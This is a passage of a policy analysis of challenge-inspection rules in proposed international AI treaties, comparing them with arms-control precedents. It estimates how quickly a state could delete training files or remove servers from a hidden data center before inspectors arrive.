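The procedure would almost certainly have caught a reactor, a plutonium plant or a hall with thousands of centrifuges, provided Iran eventually let inspectors in and allowed sampling. Even the critics accepted this. Waiting 24 days instead of one hardly matters for such sites, because the uranium or plutonium spreads too widely, and the buildings are too large, for Iran to remove them unnoticed.

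It is harder to judge whether Iran could have hidden the making of uranium parts for a bomb. Heinonen thought 24 days could be enough, but the Energy Department's experiments and Kelley's analysis suggest otherwise, as do the particles that inspectors found years later at other sites. Inspectors would probably have found some evidence, but it is less certain that they could have shown that Iran had made bomb parts and not merely handled uranium.

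A single overlooked spot at Kalaye was enough to expose Iran, but Iran had not prepared that building in advance. The hardest case to judge is a small centrifuge plant in a building designed for quick removal of equipment. The long delay hurt inspectors most with a plant like this, because they might have found the machines after 24 hours but would have depended on a leftover particle after 24 days.

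Sampling is also poor at locating uranium that Iran has moved. Particles in an empty storeroom can show that enriched uranium was once there, but not where it is now. Even if Iran opened its bombed sites to inspectors, sampling them would not account for the missing stockpile.

Inspectors would probably have missed explosive tests without uranium and the manufacture of centrifuge parts if Iran had used the full 24 days. They might still have found a witness or a building with no convincing purpose, but they would have had no uranium particles to contradict a cover story. Computer simulations would have been even easier to hide, because Iran could have deleted the files within minutes of the agency's first question. Even 24 hours' notice would be too long to prevent the deletion of such files or of the digital records of an AI training run.

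## Challenge inspections in proposed AI agreements

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access. The fullest draft of an AI agreement, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, sets out a procedure for challenge inspections in Article X and would give a suspected state 24 hours. The 24 hours would start only after a council had approved the inspection, and the United States and China could each veto that approval.

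### From a tip to the gate

Suppose the suspected 10-megawatt building is in a member state with no seat on the council. To request an inspection, another member needs "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. These include hidden clusters, restricted research and oversized training runs. One employee's account might be enough, which it would not be under the nuclear test ban treaty. The draft treats informants as a key source and requires members to offer them and their families asylum. It also forbids deliberate concealment from other members' satellites, so disguising the building could be a breach even if nothing prohibited is inside.

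The accuser can raise its concern with the suspected state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical convention allows for answering formal questions. It can instead request an inspection straight away. Asking first is more polite but gives the suspect several days' warning.

The agreement's technical body would pool intelligence from all members, and the council could propose an inspection based on the resulting analysis, without a member state having to make the accusation. This is a good feature because governments have been reluctant to demand entry themselves.

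The council can then ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. Article X sets no deadline for this decision. Once the council calls for an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. During that time the draft allows surveillance of the site, and officials from a member state may search any people or vehicles that leave.

These searches go further than those in the chemical convention and suit AI better, because someone could carry a storage drive out in a pocket. The draft supports them with two other rules. Members need approval to move AI chips, normally with 14 days' notice, and may not destroy chips without supervision. Driving a truck full of AI servers out of the facility during an inspection would therefore probably be a breach in itself.

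But when the 24 hours start, the nearest foreign official who could carry out searches at the gate may be on another continent. The draft would initially give inspectors continuous access to declared data centers, so a team at a nearby one could perhaps arrive within a few hours. Without such a team, only the host's own officials would be present, and the host could argue that their searches were enough because Article X requires only "officials from a Party". Searches at the gate also would not stop anyone from sending files out over a cable.

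Both the inspected and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved people, so the two states would not have to find candidates from scratch within the 24 hours. Recruiting inspectors may be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Recruiting might be easier under this draft, because its ban on much AI research would put many of those engineers out of work.

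Under the AI draft, a country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and the council must approve each one first. The INF Treaty also started with 20 visits a year, but each side could make them without anyone's permission.

### A suspect that can veto its own inspection

The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could approve an inspection only by consensus. The two could agree to inspect a suspected building in a third country without that country being able to block them, but inspecting a building in China would require China's approval.

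Scher and colleagues say they modeled Article X on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they dropped the rule that an accused state cannot vote on its own inspection, which is one of the convention's most important safeguards.

The draft requires consensus for political reasons. Its power structure follows the distribution of AI development, and its drafters doubt that any agreement could work without both the United States and China. Each country would also run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned. The veto would do little harm at declared sites, because the two countries' inspectors would often be there anyway. For example, a training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The veto would do the most harm at hidden sites, where challenge inspections are most needed.

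The council can delegate some of its powers to the technical body, but this does not solve the problem because each council member can veto that body's decisions too.

The draft is much more permissive about force than about inspections. Article XII allows a member to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that another state is trying to build superhuman AI in breach of the agreement. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The council reviews them but does not have to approve them first, so the United States could bomb a Chinese building without China's consent, although it would need that consent to inspect the building.

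The best defense of this arrangement is that a suspect under threat of attack might choose to let inspectors in, but relying on this is dangerous between two nuclear powers. The draft expects states to try sanctions or the UN Security Council before using force, except in emergencies, but China and the United States can each also veto action in the Council. An inspection could settle a false suspicion long before states turn to force, which is a strong reason not to let the suspect block it.

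### The version published with the book

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty text on the book's website has an Article X that differs from the paper's mainly in who approves an inspection and who carries it out.

| | Paper | Book's website | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|---|
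| Approval | Consensus of the council | Majority of the council | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object |
| Deadline for the council | None | None | 12 hours |
| Time until access | 24 hours from the council's call | 24 hours from the agency's call | Up to 120 hours from notice at an undeclared site |
| Searches at the exits | People and vehicles | People and vehicles | Vehicles, but not private cars or people |
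| Inspectors | Anyone both sides approve | Agency staff both sides approve | Staff of the OPCW |
| Yearly limit | 20 per country | 20 per country | None |
| Length of inspection | Not specified | Not specified | 84 hours |

Majority approval is the better rule because no single member of a larger council could block an inspection of itself. But it would make no difference on a council of two, where a majority means both members. If the book's version also started with only the United States and China, each could veto inspections until they admitted a third member.

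Past treaties also offer some support for using the agency's own staff. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms in arms-control agreements and found 13 that involved challenges. International bodies were responsible for nine of those 13, although they ran only 21% of the 99. The number of challenge mechanisms is small, and the study counted what treaties provide for, not inspections that took place. Still, an accused government would find it harder to dismiss a report from an international agency than one from its rival's inspectors.

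### What both versions leave open

Neither version has rules for drawing a site's perimeter. A data center may share a campus with offices, an electrical substation and other computer halls, and the staff could move storage drives to any of them. A host could open one hall and claim to have granted access to the site. The two sides could also spend much of the 24 hours arguing over what the site includes.

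Managed access is also missing. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and report only what is relevant to the agreement. Daley argues that trusting the inspector is not enough, because even an honest check of a training run could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize computing power and which sites do national-security work. He wants a technical way to separate the compliance finding from everything else, and records the inspected state can use to check what inspectors collected and kept. The aim is sensible, but he admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a national intelligence service.

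To protect secrets, the paper's draft lets sensitive declared clusters have more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. It has no similar rule for challenge inspections, so a host would have to improvise its own restrictions and would probably write them in its own favor. Third countries would also worry because the technical body must share all inspection results with the United States and China.

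The most serious gap for an AI inspection is that neither version lists what inspectors may do inside a facility. They could presumably count chips, but to prove an illegal training run they would also need access to logs, storage and staff. Elsewhere, the paper's draft forbids inspectors at approved training runs from removing data or storage devices. If the same rule applied to challenge inspections, inspectors would have to do all their analysis on site, and the draft does not give them a minimum stay.

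States outside the agreement would have no duty to admit inspectors, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to join formally. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement for inspections there, like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

The host "must" grant access, so a refusal would be a breach, but Article X sets no penalty for it. Under Article XI, the council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring or the surrender of chips, calling for sanctions, or recommending Protective Actions. It would first have to find that a violation had occurred, which presumably also requires consensus. If so, a council member that refused inspectors could block the finding against itself.

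A state under suspicion would find it harder to leave the draft agreement than North Korea did to leave the NPT. The draft requires 12 months' notice instead of the NPT's three, and the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters under supervision. However, a government that had just refused inspectors might refuse to comply with these terms too.

An annex could fill most of these gaps, and the draft leaves several other technical details to annexes. But the missing rules are more than a minor detail, since governments took eight years to negotiate the equivalent rules for chemical inspections.

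### How common the idea is

Challenge inspections are less established in proposed AI agreements than the 2026 survey by Koopmanschap and Barten suggests, which found them in six of eight proposals. Four of the eight are studies of verification methods, which naturally include many options. Only the other four set limits on AI training, and just two of those include challenge inspections: Scher and colleagues' draft and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and others.

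Two of the proposals, Miotti and others' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, leave out challenge inspections. They would rely on licenses, approval before training, and ways to shut chips off. Their ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP makes the omission easier to defend, because only a very large cluster could exceed it within months.

Scher and colleagues' draft allows challenge inspections at any suspected site, so the survey is too narrow in classifying them as a way to check monitored sites and not to find hidden ones. The draft rates inspections as very useful for clusters as small as 100 H100-equivalents. It rates satellites as very useful only from about 10,000, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. Inspectors looking for small clusters would therefore depend on informants, sales records and smuggling investigations.

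Inspectors may have a lot to find. Starting from an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that roughly a million may have no traceable owner. Many of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, but if they were as powerful as H100s, a million would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000.

### What the other proposals add

Wasil and colleagues' 2024 proposal would have inspectors visit chip factories as well as data centers. Scher and Thiergart's study is broader, and Koopmanschap and Barten count up to a hundred measures in it. Of the eight, only Scher and Thiergart's study suggests searching for hidden sites with geophysical sensors, which pick up signals such as ground vibrations. Baker and colleagues include challenge inspections but expect to rely mostly on other methods.

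*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) discusses the unequal burden of proof when a state has to show that it has not done something. Inspectors could disprove a government's claim to have no hidden clusters by finding one, but they could not prove the claim however many empty buildings they found. A challenge inspection can therefore settle a suspicion about one building without showing that the whole country is complying.

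The newer proposals give more detail on how an inspection might start and what it might look for. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes international search warrants for buildings, files and computers. The warrants would target illegal research, which can require far fewer chips than illegal training. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading AI models took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Under the 2025 draft, anyone could legally own that many without declaring them, so counting chips would not show whether illegal research was taking place. Scher expects researchers to keep notes on their ideas and experiments, which a search might find.

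An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrants. This would be a clear improvement on the council in the draft Scher co-wrote, because the host would consent once to the judge rather than separately to each search. Politics could still interfere, since a government could refuse to agree on a judge. In the United States, a private owner might still insist on a warrant from an American court.

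Scher ranks these searches fifth of eight ways to deal with secret projects, behind informants, two kinds of intelligence gathering, and interviews. That order makes sense because inspectors need one of those sources to know where to go. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem, particularly once AI systems can do most AI research. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, so it would have fewer potential informants.

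Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely first on a worldwide monitoring network that collects data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and would also visit when something looked wrong or a state asked. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The proposal is still a sketch from a two-day research event, and it does not specify how large an anomaly should be to prompt an inspection.

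Daley's version would require less of governments. The United States and China could train models of any size, but they would have to declare runs above an agreed size in advance and accept monitoring. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access if it found signs of cheating. Inspectors would still have to show that an undeclared run exceeded the agreed size, but a state would have less reason to hide such a run, because declaring it would make it legal.

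Daley also calls for a "rapid challenge process", because finding a training run after someone has trained and copied the model is too late for a warning. He does not say how many hours the process should take. His suggested penalties, such as tighter inspections or suspended market access, are more usable than many in the 2025 draft because a government could impose them without risking a war. But he accepts that a country expecting a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to join.

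Chinese and Western researchers jointly wrote the most recent of these proposals, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each country could check, and considers three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The proposal is much more cautious than a treaty text with a 24-hour deadline, and probably closer to what the two governments could discuss now.

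### What governments have proposed

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally proposed a treaty text that includes challenge inspections for AI. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but their announcements so far cover dialogue and warnings, not access to each other's data centers.

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the AI talks as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that in September the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China called it the AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China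 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to send the other prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not help much with a project that one government wanted to hide, because each government would be reporting on its own models.

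On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, which any treaty restricting it would need to do. They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

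Scher and colleagues describe one hypothetical path from talks like these to their full agreement. It starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, followed by secure communication channels and confidential exchanges of data center locations and capacities. The two countries would then test ways to check how each other's chips are used. Challenge inspections would begin only with the agreement, in the fourth of six stages. The summits of 2026 have produced parts of the first two stages. Exchanging data center locations would be a useful next step, because each government could then check a suspicious building against the other's list before deciding whether to ask about it.

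## How much evidence of training would survive until inspectors arrive

Scher and colleagues' draft would get inspectors into a suspected site 24 hours after a council called for the inspection, while the Chemical Weapons Convention can take 120 hours. Either delay gives a host enough time to delete training logs, which takes minutes, but probably not enough to remove a 10-megawatt power connection, which would be difficult even in a month.

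The suspected building with the cooling towers can serve as a test. Suppose it is undeclared and holds 10,000 H100s, in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. An H100's rated speed is 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 40% of that goes into useful training work, an assumption on the cautious side, the whole building performs

10,000 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.

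At that rate it passes the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. With the faster 8-bit arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, it takes the 1.2 days given earlier. Either way, a run that began when the host received notice under the chemical convention could finish before inspectors went in. The figures below for deleting files and moving servers are also assumptions.

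### Files that last minutes

A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter occupies 2 bytes. Sending it out over a link of 100 gigabits a second would take

2 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 8 / 10<sup>11</sup> = 160 seconds.

A slower connection would not give inspectors much more time. The transfer takes 11 minutes at 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the draft treats separate servers as one networked cluster. Even over an ordinary 1-gigabit office line, it would take less than four and a half hours, under half the wait before entry under the INF Treaty.

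A trillion parameters is probably an overestimate for this building. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), and developers use around 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would then produce a model of about 90 billion parameters, and the operator could transfer its 180 gigabytes off-site in 15 seconds. Some developers build larger models that use only part of their parameters on each token, so a 2-terabyte model is still possible.

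Checkpoints for resuming a run are larger than files that hold only the model's weights, because they also store the optimizer's state for each parameter. At an assumed 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter checkpoint would take about 21 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The logs that record a run's progress are far smaller. The chips' own memory loses its contents when the power is turned off.

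A violator could keep the model by sending a copy of these files elsewhere, and could delete them to remove the proof that it trained one. Inspectors might arrive in time to find the logs but too late to stop the host from sending the model elsewhere. If the host had deleted everything, they would not know whether a model existed.

Deletion is sometimes incomplete. Forensic specialists may recover fragments from a drive, and an engineer may have kept notes or an old copy of the training code on a laptop. UNSCOM's inspectors found the most useful Iraqi papers because somebody had failed to remove them. But an inspection system cannot count on such mistakes, so treaty drafters should assume that any file under the host's sole control may be gone by the first hour.

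### Servers that take days to move

The chips are a different matter. Assume that a server weighs about 130 kilograms and that four people need half an hour to disconnect it, take it out of its rack and load it onto a truck. With *S* servers and *k* teams working without a break, clearing the building takes

*T* = *S* × 0.5 / *k* hours.

Ten teams, or 40 people at any one time, would move 20 servers an hour and need 62.5 hours to move all 1,250. With half as many people the job would take 125 hours, and with twice as many it would take about 31. At 50 servers to a truck there would be 25 loads, and satellites might well detect that much traffic at a building already under suspicion. The move would also add 40 people to those who knew what had been inside.

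Removing only some of the servers would not help the host much. Under the draft, an undeclared site may hold no more than 16 H100-equivalents, which is two of these servers, so the host would have to remove the other 1,248. Doing that in 24 hours would take 26 teams, with more than 100 people working between the racks at once. In the same time, the ten teams would leave behind 770 servers with 6,160 chips, 385 times the allowance.

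If the host broke the machines, their chips would still count, because the draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. The draft also forbids members to split up a cluster or rotate chips among sites to stay under the limit, so moving the servers into dozens of small rooms elsewhere would be a further breach.

An emptied hall would still contain racks, cabling and cooling pipes built for the removed machines. This would look very suspicious, but the host could say the hall had been a cryptocurrency mine. Inspectors would need evidence from outside the building to contradict that.

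### Power connections, purchases and people

A 10-megawatt site needs a substation or a heavy feed from the grid, and a cooling plant to match. Removing them would probably take weeks. Scher and colleagues add that burying a power line takes a long time and is visible to satellites. Archived images would therefore show when the equipment appeared, and the requesting state would hold its own copies.

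Electricity records are more informative than they first seem, although mainly in the host's favor. At the assumed speed, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP uses about 700 megawatt-hours. If the chips somehow ran at their full theoretical 8-bit speed, it would use about 140. A trustworthy meter showing that 10,000 H100s had used less than that would rule out a forbidden run. (Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, so inspectors would have to know which chips were there.)

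High electricity use would not prove that a forbidden training run took place. In a year of continuous operation the building would use about 88,000 megawatt-hours, enough for more than 120 forbidden runs, but its chips might have been used only to answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use, at least when a capable government is trying to mislead the inspectors. A state-owned utility could also falsify the meter readings, although it could not change another government's thermal satellite images.

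Purchase records may last for years, partly because companies other than the buyer keep them too. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would have cost around $310 million, and the seller, the server manufacturer and several banks would have recorded parts of the sale. Scher and colleagues want verifiers to examine sales records from the previous few years. But they estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for 10 to 100 sites of this size. Records for those chips might lead only to a trading company that no longer exists.

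People remember for longer than three days, but they would have little to remember from a short run. At the failure rate Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model, a 2.9-day run on 10,000 chips would suffer about 14 interruptions. These would lead to a few repair tickets and some replaced parts, which technicians could easily confuse with any other week's work. The electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers who built the site would make better witnesses. They could describe a large data center, but most would not know what its owner trained there.

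### Four timetables against the same building

The table compares four inspection timetables, using the slower training speed and the crew of 40. Each column starts when the host learns for certain which site the inspectors want to see.

| | INF Treaty | AI draft | Chemical convention | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait before entry | 10 hours | 24 hours | 120 hours | 24 days |
| Weights, checkpoints and logs | May be gone | May be gone | May be gone | May be gone |
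| Servers left if nobody watches the exits | 1,050 | 770 | 0 | 0 |
| Servers left if inspectors watch from the first hour | 1,230 | 1,230 | 1,230 | 1,230 |
| Power feed and cooling plant | Present | Present | Probably present | Perhaps partly removed |
| Purchase records and witnesses | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| Training possible during the wait | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

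The INF column shows the most favorable results but is the least realistic, because the treaty covered only listed sites and inspectors could not have used it to enter a hidden data center.

Iran Watch's 24-day count doesn't include the IAEA's earlier questions. Iran would already have learned from those questions which place worried the agency.

Inspectors can also arrive later under the AI draft than its column indicates. If the accuser first asks for an explanation, the host could have six days' warning, a day more than under the chemical convention, plus however long the council deliberates.

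None of the four timetables is short enough to protect the files. The INF Treaty's ten hours is more than 200 times as long as the 160-second transfer. Cutting the wait from 120 hours to 24, or from 24 to 10, would therefore save many servers, but quite possibly wouldn't save any logs.

Arriving sooner does improve inspectors' chances of interrupting a run. Suppose the notice arrives at a random moment during a 2.9-day run. Inspectors who enter ten hours later have an 86% chance of getting there before the run ends, and those who enter after 24 hours have a 65% chance. With Scher and colleagues' faster arithmetic, which shortens the run, the chances fall to 64% and 14%. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Iran deal, inspectors would have no chance of interrupting the run if the host used all the time allowed.

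These percentages are too favorable, because they hold only if suspicion arises in the same week as the run. Analysts would need time to study the images and governments would need time to decide, so a run this short would most likely be over before anyone sent a notice. Interrupting the run would also achieve less than it seems, because the host could save a checkpoint, stop the machines and resume elsewhere.

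With the assumed crew, the 120-hour wait forces the host to choose between finishing a training run that has only just begun and clearing the building. Finishing the run takes 69 hours and clearing the building afterwards takes another 63, for a total of 132, which is 12 hours too long. If the run was already half finished when the notice came, the host would have time for both. A larger crew would also give it time for both, so negotiators should not rely much on this limit.

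### Watching the exits from the first hour

The row for watched exits is the same in every column. If inspectors reach the gates within an hour, 20 servers have left at the assumed pace and 1,230 are still inside, with 9,840 chips. From then on the host can either keep the servers in the building or drive them past the inspectors, so the inspectors will know about them whether they enter after ten hours or after 24 days. Even the 20 servers that left would hold 160 chips, and keeping them together at any undeclared site would break the draft's limit again.

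Under the exit rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a moderate amount of evidence would survive. Inspectors may not reach the perimeter until 48 hours after the host learns which site will be inspected. By then the crew would have removed 960 servers, leaving 290, with 2,320 chips. Inspectors could film and search any truck that left after that, so despite the delay they could probably establish that there had been a large cluster, as long as the host had no more than 40 people moving it. A crew of 65 could remove every server before the inspectors arrived.

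For counting chips, then, watching the exits early is more useful than entering early. Governments should also find it easier to accept, since people outside a fence learn few secrets. A host could take four days to cover sensitive equipment, provided that somebody trustworthy was at the gates on the first day. At large campuses, inspectors could also use a rule from the INF Treaty's inspection protocol, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Before searching a building, INF inspectors could post people at its doors, and nothing big enough to hold a treaty item could leave until they had checked it.

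Guards at the gates could not protect files by themselves. The host would also have to disconnect the outside lines and stop all deletion as soon as it received notice. An agreement can require this, but inspectors who arrived later would have trouble confirming that the host had done it. The network provider's traffic totals might show 2 terabytes going out in the first hour, but that is an ordinary amount for a data center. Compliance would be much easier to check if someone other than the host already held records that the host could not alter unnoticed.

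### The same case with 16 chips

The draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s undeclared. They come in two servers, which together weigh about 260 kilograms and fit in a van. Scher and colleagues chose that limit partly because training on so few chips is slow. The times below use the same 40% assumption as before.

| Limit in the draft | 10,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, above which a run needs approval | 42 minutes | 18 days |
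| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the most anyone may use to train an existing model further | 7 hours | 6 months |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, above which all runs are banned | 2.9 days | 5 years |

At Scher and colleagues' faster speed, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lowest limit, ten weeks to reach the limit on further training, and two years to reach the highest limit. They accept that people could use undeclared chips to exceed the lowest limit, and consider training on that scale harmless with 2025 methods. Exceeding the limit on further training is more troubling, because developers have published the weights of many powerful models, and someone with 16 chips could give one of them a forbidden amount of extra training in two and a half to six months.

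An inspection could hardly ever prove that someone had used two servers for prohibited training. The servers themselves are legal, so counting them establishes nothing, and the only evidence would be files that the owner could delete before letting the inspectors in. Finding the site would be no easier. Even 100 H100 GPUs fit in a 12-meter container, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that such a container needs the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

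With a third server the site holds 24 chips. Possessing that many is a breach, which inspectors could in principle prove by counting them. But one team of four could load all three servers into the van in an hour and a half, before inspectors arrived under any of the four timetables. A watch on the site that began after an hour would catch only the last server, and having one server is legal.

A single team could remove 48 servers in 24 hours. If nobody watches the exits during that time, inspectors who enter after 24 hours can rely on finding an illegal number of chips only at sites that started with more than about 400. A site with 400 chips is still dangerous under the draft's standards, since it could complete a forbidden training run in about ten weeks, and it would be very hard to find from orbit.

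### Proving a cluster and proving a run

Inspectors who want to prove that a forbidden cluster exists need to see only three of the suspected site's 1,250 servers. The host can cover its screens and log off its computers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but inspectors can still count the servers. If the host limits inspectors to a random sample of rooms, almost any room full of racks would contain enough servers.

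To prove that a run was forbidden, inspectors have to establish that the chips were training a model, that the work belonged to a single run, and that its total computation passed the limit. The total is hard to infer even when inspectors know exactly how long the machines were busy. If all 10,000 chips spent two full days on one run, the total would be 6.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, which is under the limit, but 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic at 50%, which is over it. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so whether the run broke the limit would depend on software settings that leave no trace on the hardware.

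Even the finished model might not be enough. The rule of thumb for a run's size is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Inspectors who found the weights of a 90-billion-parameter model could work out *N*, but weights do not record *D*. With 1.7 trillion tokens the run would have taken 9.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just under the ban, and with 2 trillion it would have taken 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A checkpoint that stored the number of training steps might settle the question, if inspectors also learned how many tokens went into each step.

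Inspectors could try to judge the size of a training run from what the model can do, but training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that once required 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need less than 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> three years later. A surprisingly capable model would justify more questions, but it might have come from a small run with better methods.

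Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that inspectors could begin counting chips immediately, without new technology, but that most methods for verifying how chips are used still needed years of research.

### What this means for writing the rule

An agreement that relies on challenge inspections should therefore make it an offense to possess an undeclared cluster, whatever its chips have been used for, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. If an agreement only capped training runs, inspectors would have to search the suspected building for the evidence most likely to have disappeared. Requiring members to declare every cluster above some size would fix most of the problem, and would suit even a lenient agreement that let them train models of any size.

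Negotiators could add a rule that if inspectors find a large undeclared cluster and no credible account of its work, the chips are presumed to have been training a model for as long as they had power, unless the host shows otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the party that controlled the records, so deleting them would no longer help it. The draft has a narrower presumption, that unauthorized development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superhuman AI. That settles the violator's purpose but not how much training took place. The wider presumption would be harsh on a careless university with 24 chips, so it should probably apply only to clusters of several hundred chips or more.

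Rules on use are still necessary at declared data centers, where possession is legal. Inspectors there can insist on records that begin long before any suspicion arises, and can check them during a challenge inspection instead of searching for whatever the host chose to keep.

A lower size limit for undeclared clusters makes more hidden sites illegal and leaves the host more servers to remove, but it also covers more owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide drawing more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly the demand of 100 H100s. These figures cover data centers of all kinds, date from 2023, and are probably too low by now. An inspectorate could plausibly keep track of a thousand sites, but 30,000 would be much harder.

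A higher ceiling on training would give inspectors more time. The suspected building would need 29 days to reach Al Ramiah and others' limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the notice came at a random point in such a run, even inspectors who entered 120 hours later would interrupt it 83% of the time. But everyone could then train models with ten times as much computation, which Scher and colleagues would consider far too dangerous.

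The advantage of hardware rules may not last. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling to a third of its previous level each year, the work of 10,000 chips today would take about 3,300 next year and 370 in three years. In a little under six years, it would take only 16, which would fit in a van. Scher and colleagues give this decline as a main reason for restricting research on better training methods, the part of their draft that challenge inspections are least able to enforce.

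## Who can demand or stop an inspection, and what a refusal proves

Inspectors who reached a large hidden data center within a day could probably still count its servers. But first somebody has to request the inspection, the other members have to allow it, and the suspected state has to let the inspectors in. Depending on the rules, that state might need 31 votes to stop the inspection or only its own.

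### What it takes to start an inspection

In the table, "AI draft (paper)" is the text by Scher and colleagues, and "AI draft (book)" is the version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Agreement | Who may ask | Evidence needed | Who decides | Can the suspect vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Either side, within its quota | None | Nobody else | No vote |
| Chemical convention | Any member | "All appropriate information" behind the concern | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 vote to block it | No |
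| Test ban | Any member | Technical data | 30 of 51 must approve | No |
| Iran deal | The IAEA | Written reasons, after Iran's explanation has failed | Five of eight, if Iran disputes access | Yes |
| AI draft (paper) | Any member, or the council itself | "Credible information" | Consensus of the council, at first the United States and China | Yes |
| AI draft (book) | Any member, or the council itself | "Credible information" | Majority of the council, or eight of 15 | Yes |

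The figure of 15 comes from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the full text on the book's website. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other members would elect ten more, so no suspect could block a majority on its own.

The council's voting rule matters more than the formal standard of evidence because, as Asada points out, how much an accuser must show in practice depends on it. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it, so the suspected state's allies would have to argue that the request is frivolous or abusive. Under the test ban, the accuser has to persuade 30 governments, and a seismic record that meets the treaty's standard might not convince them.

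The test ban's negotiators disagreed about how the council should approve inspections and what evidence could support a request. *Article IV*, a commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes one group that wanted inspections to proceed unless the council stopped them and another that wanted to require a vote in favor, in some versions by two thirds. They compromised on 30 votes in favor. Some governments also wanted to exclude evidence from national technical means, such as satellites, because they expected the few states with good satellites to use them selectively. The United States insisted on allowing this evidence.

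The same complaint would arise under an AI agreement, since the United States and China would hold most of the intelligence. The AI drafts' looser wording is still the better choice, because the best lead on a hidden training run may be a tip from an engineer. Other members may be unable to check an anonymous source's claim themselves, but an inspection is meant to check it.

### A council divided between Washington and Beijing

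Suppose the United States demands an inspection in China. Each country has 25% to 30% of the council on its side, counting itself, and the other members are uncommitted.

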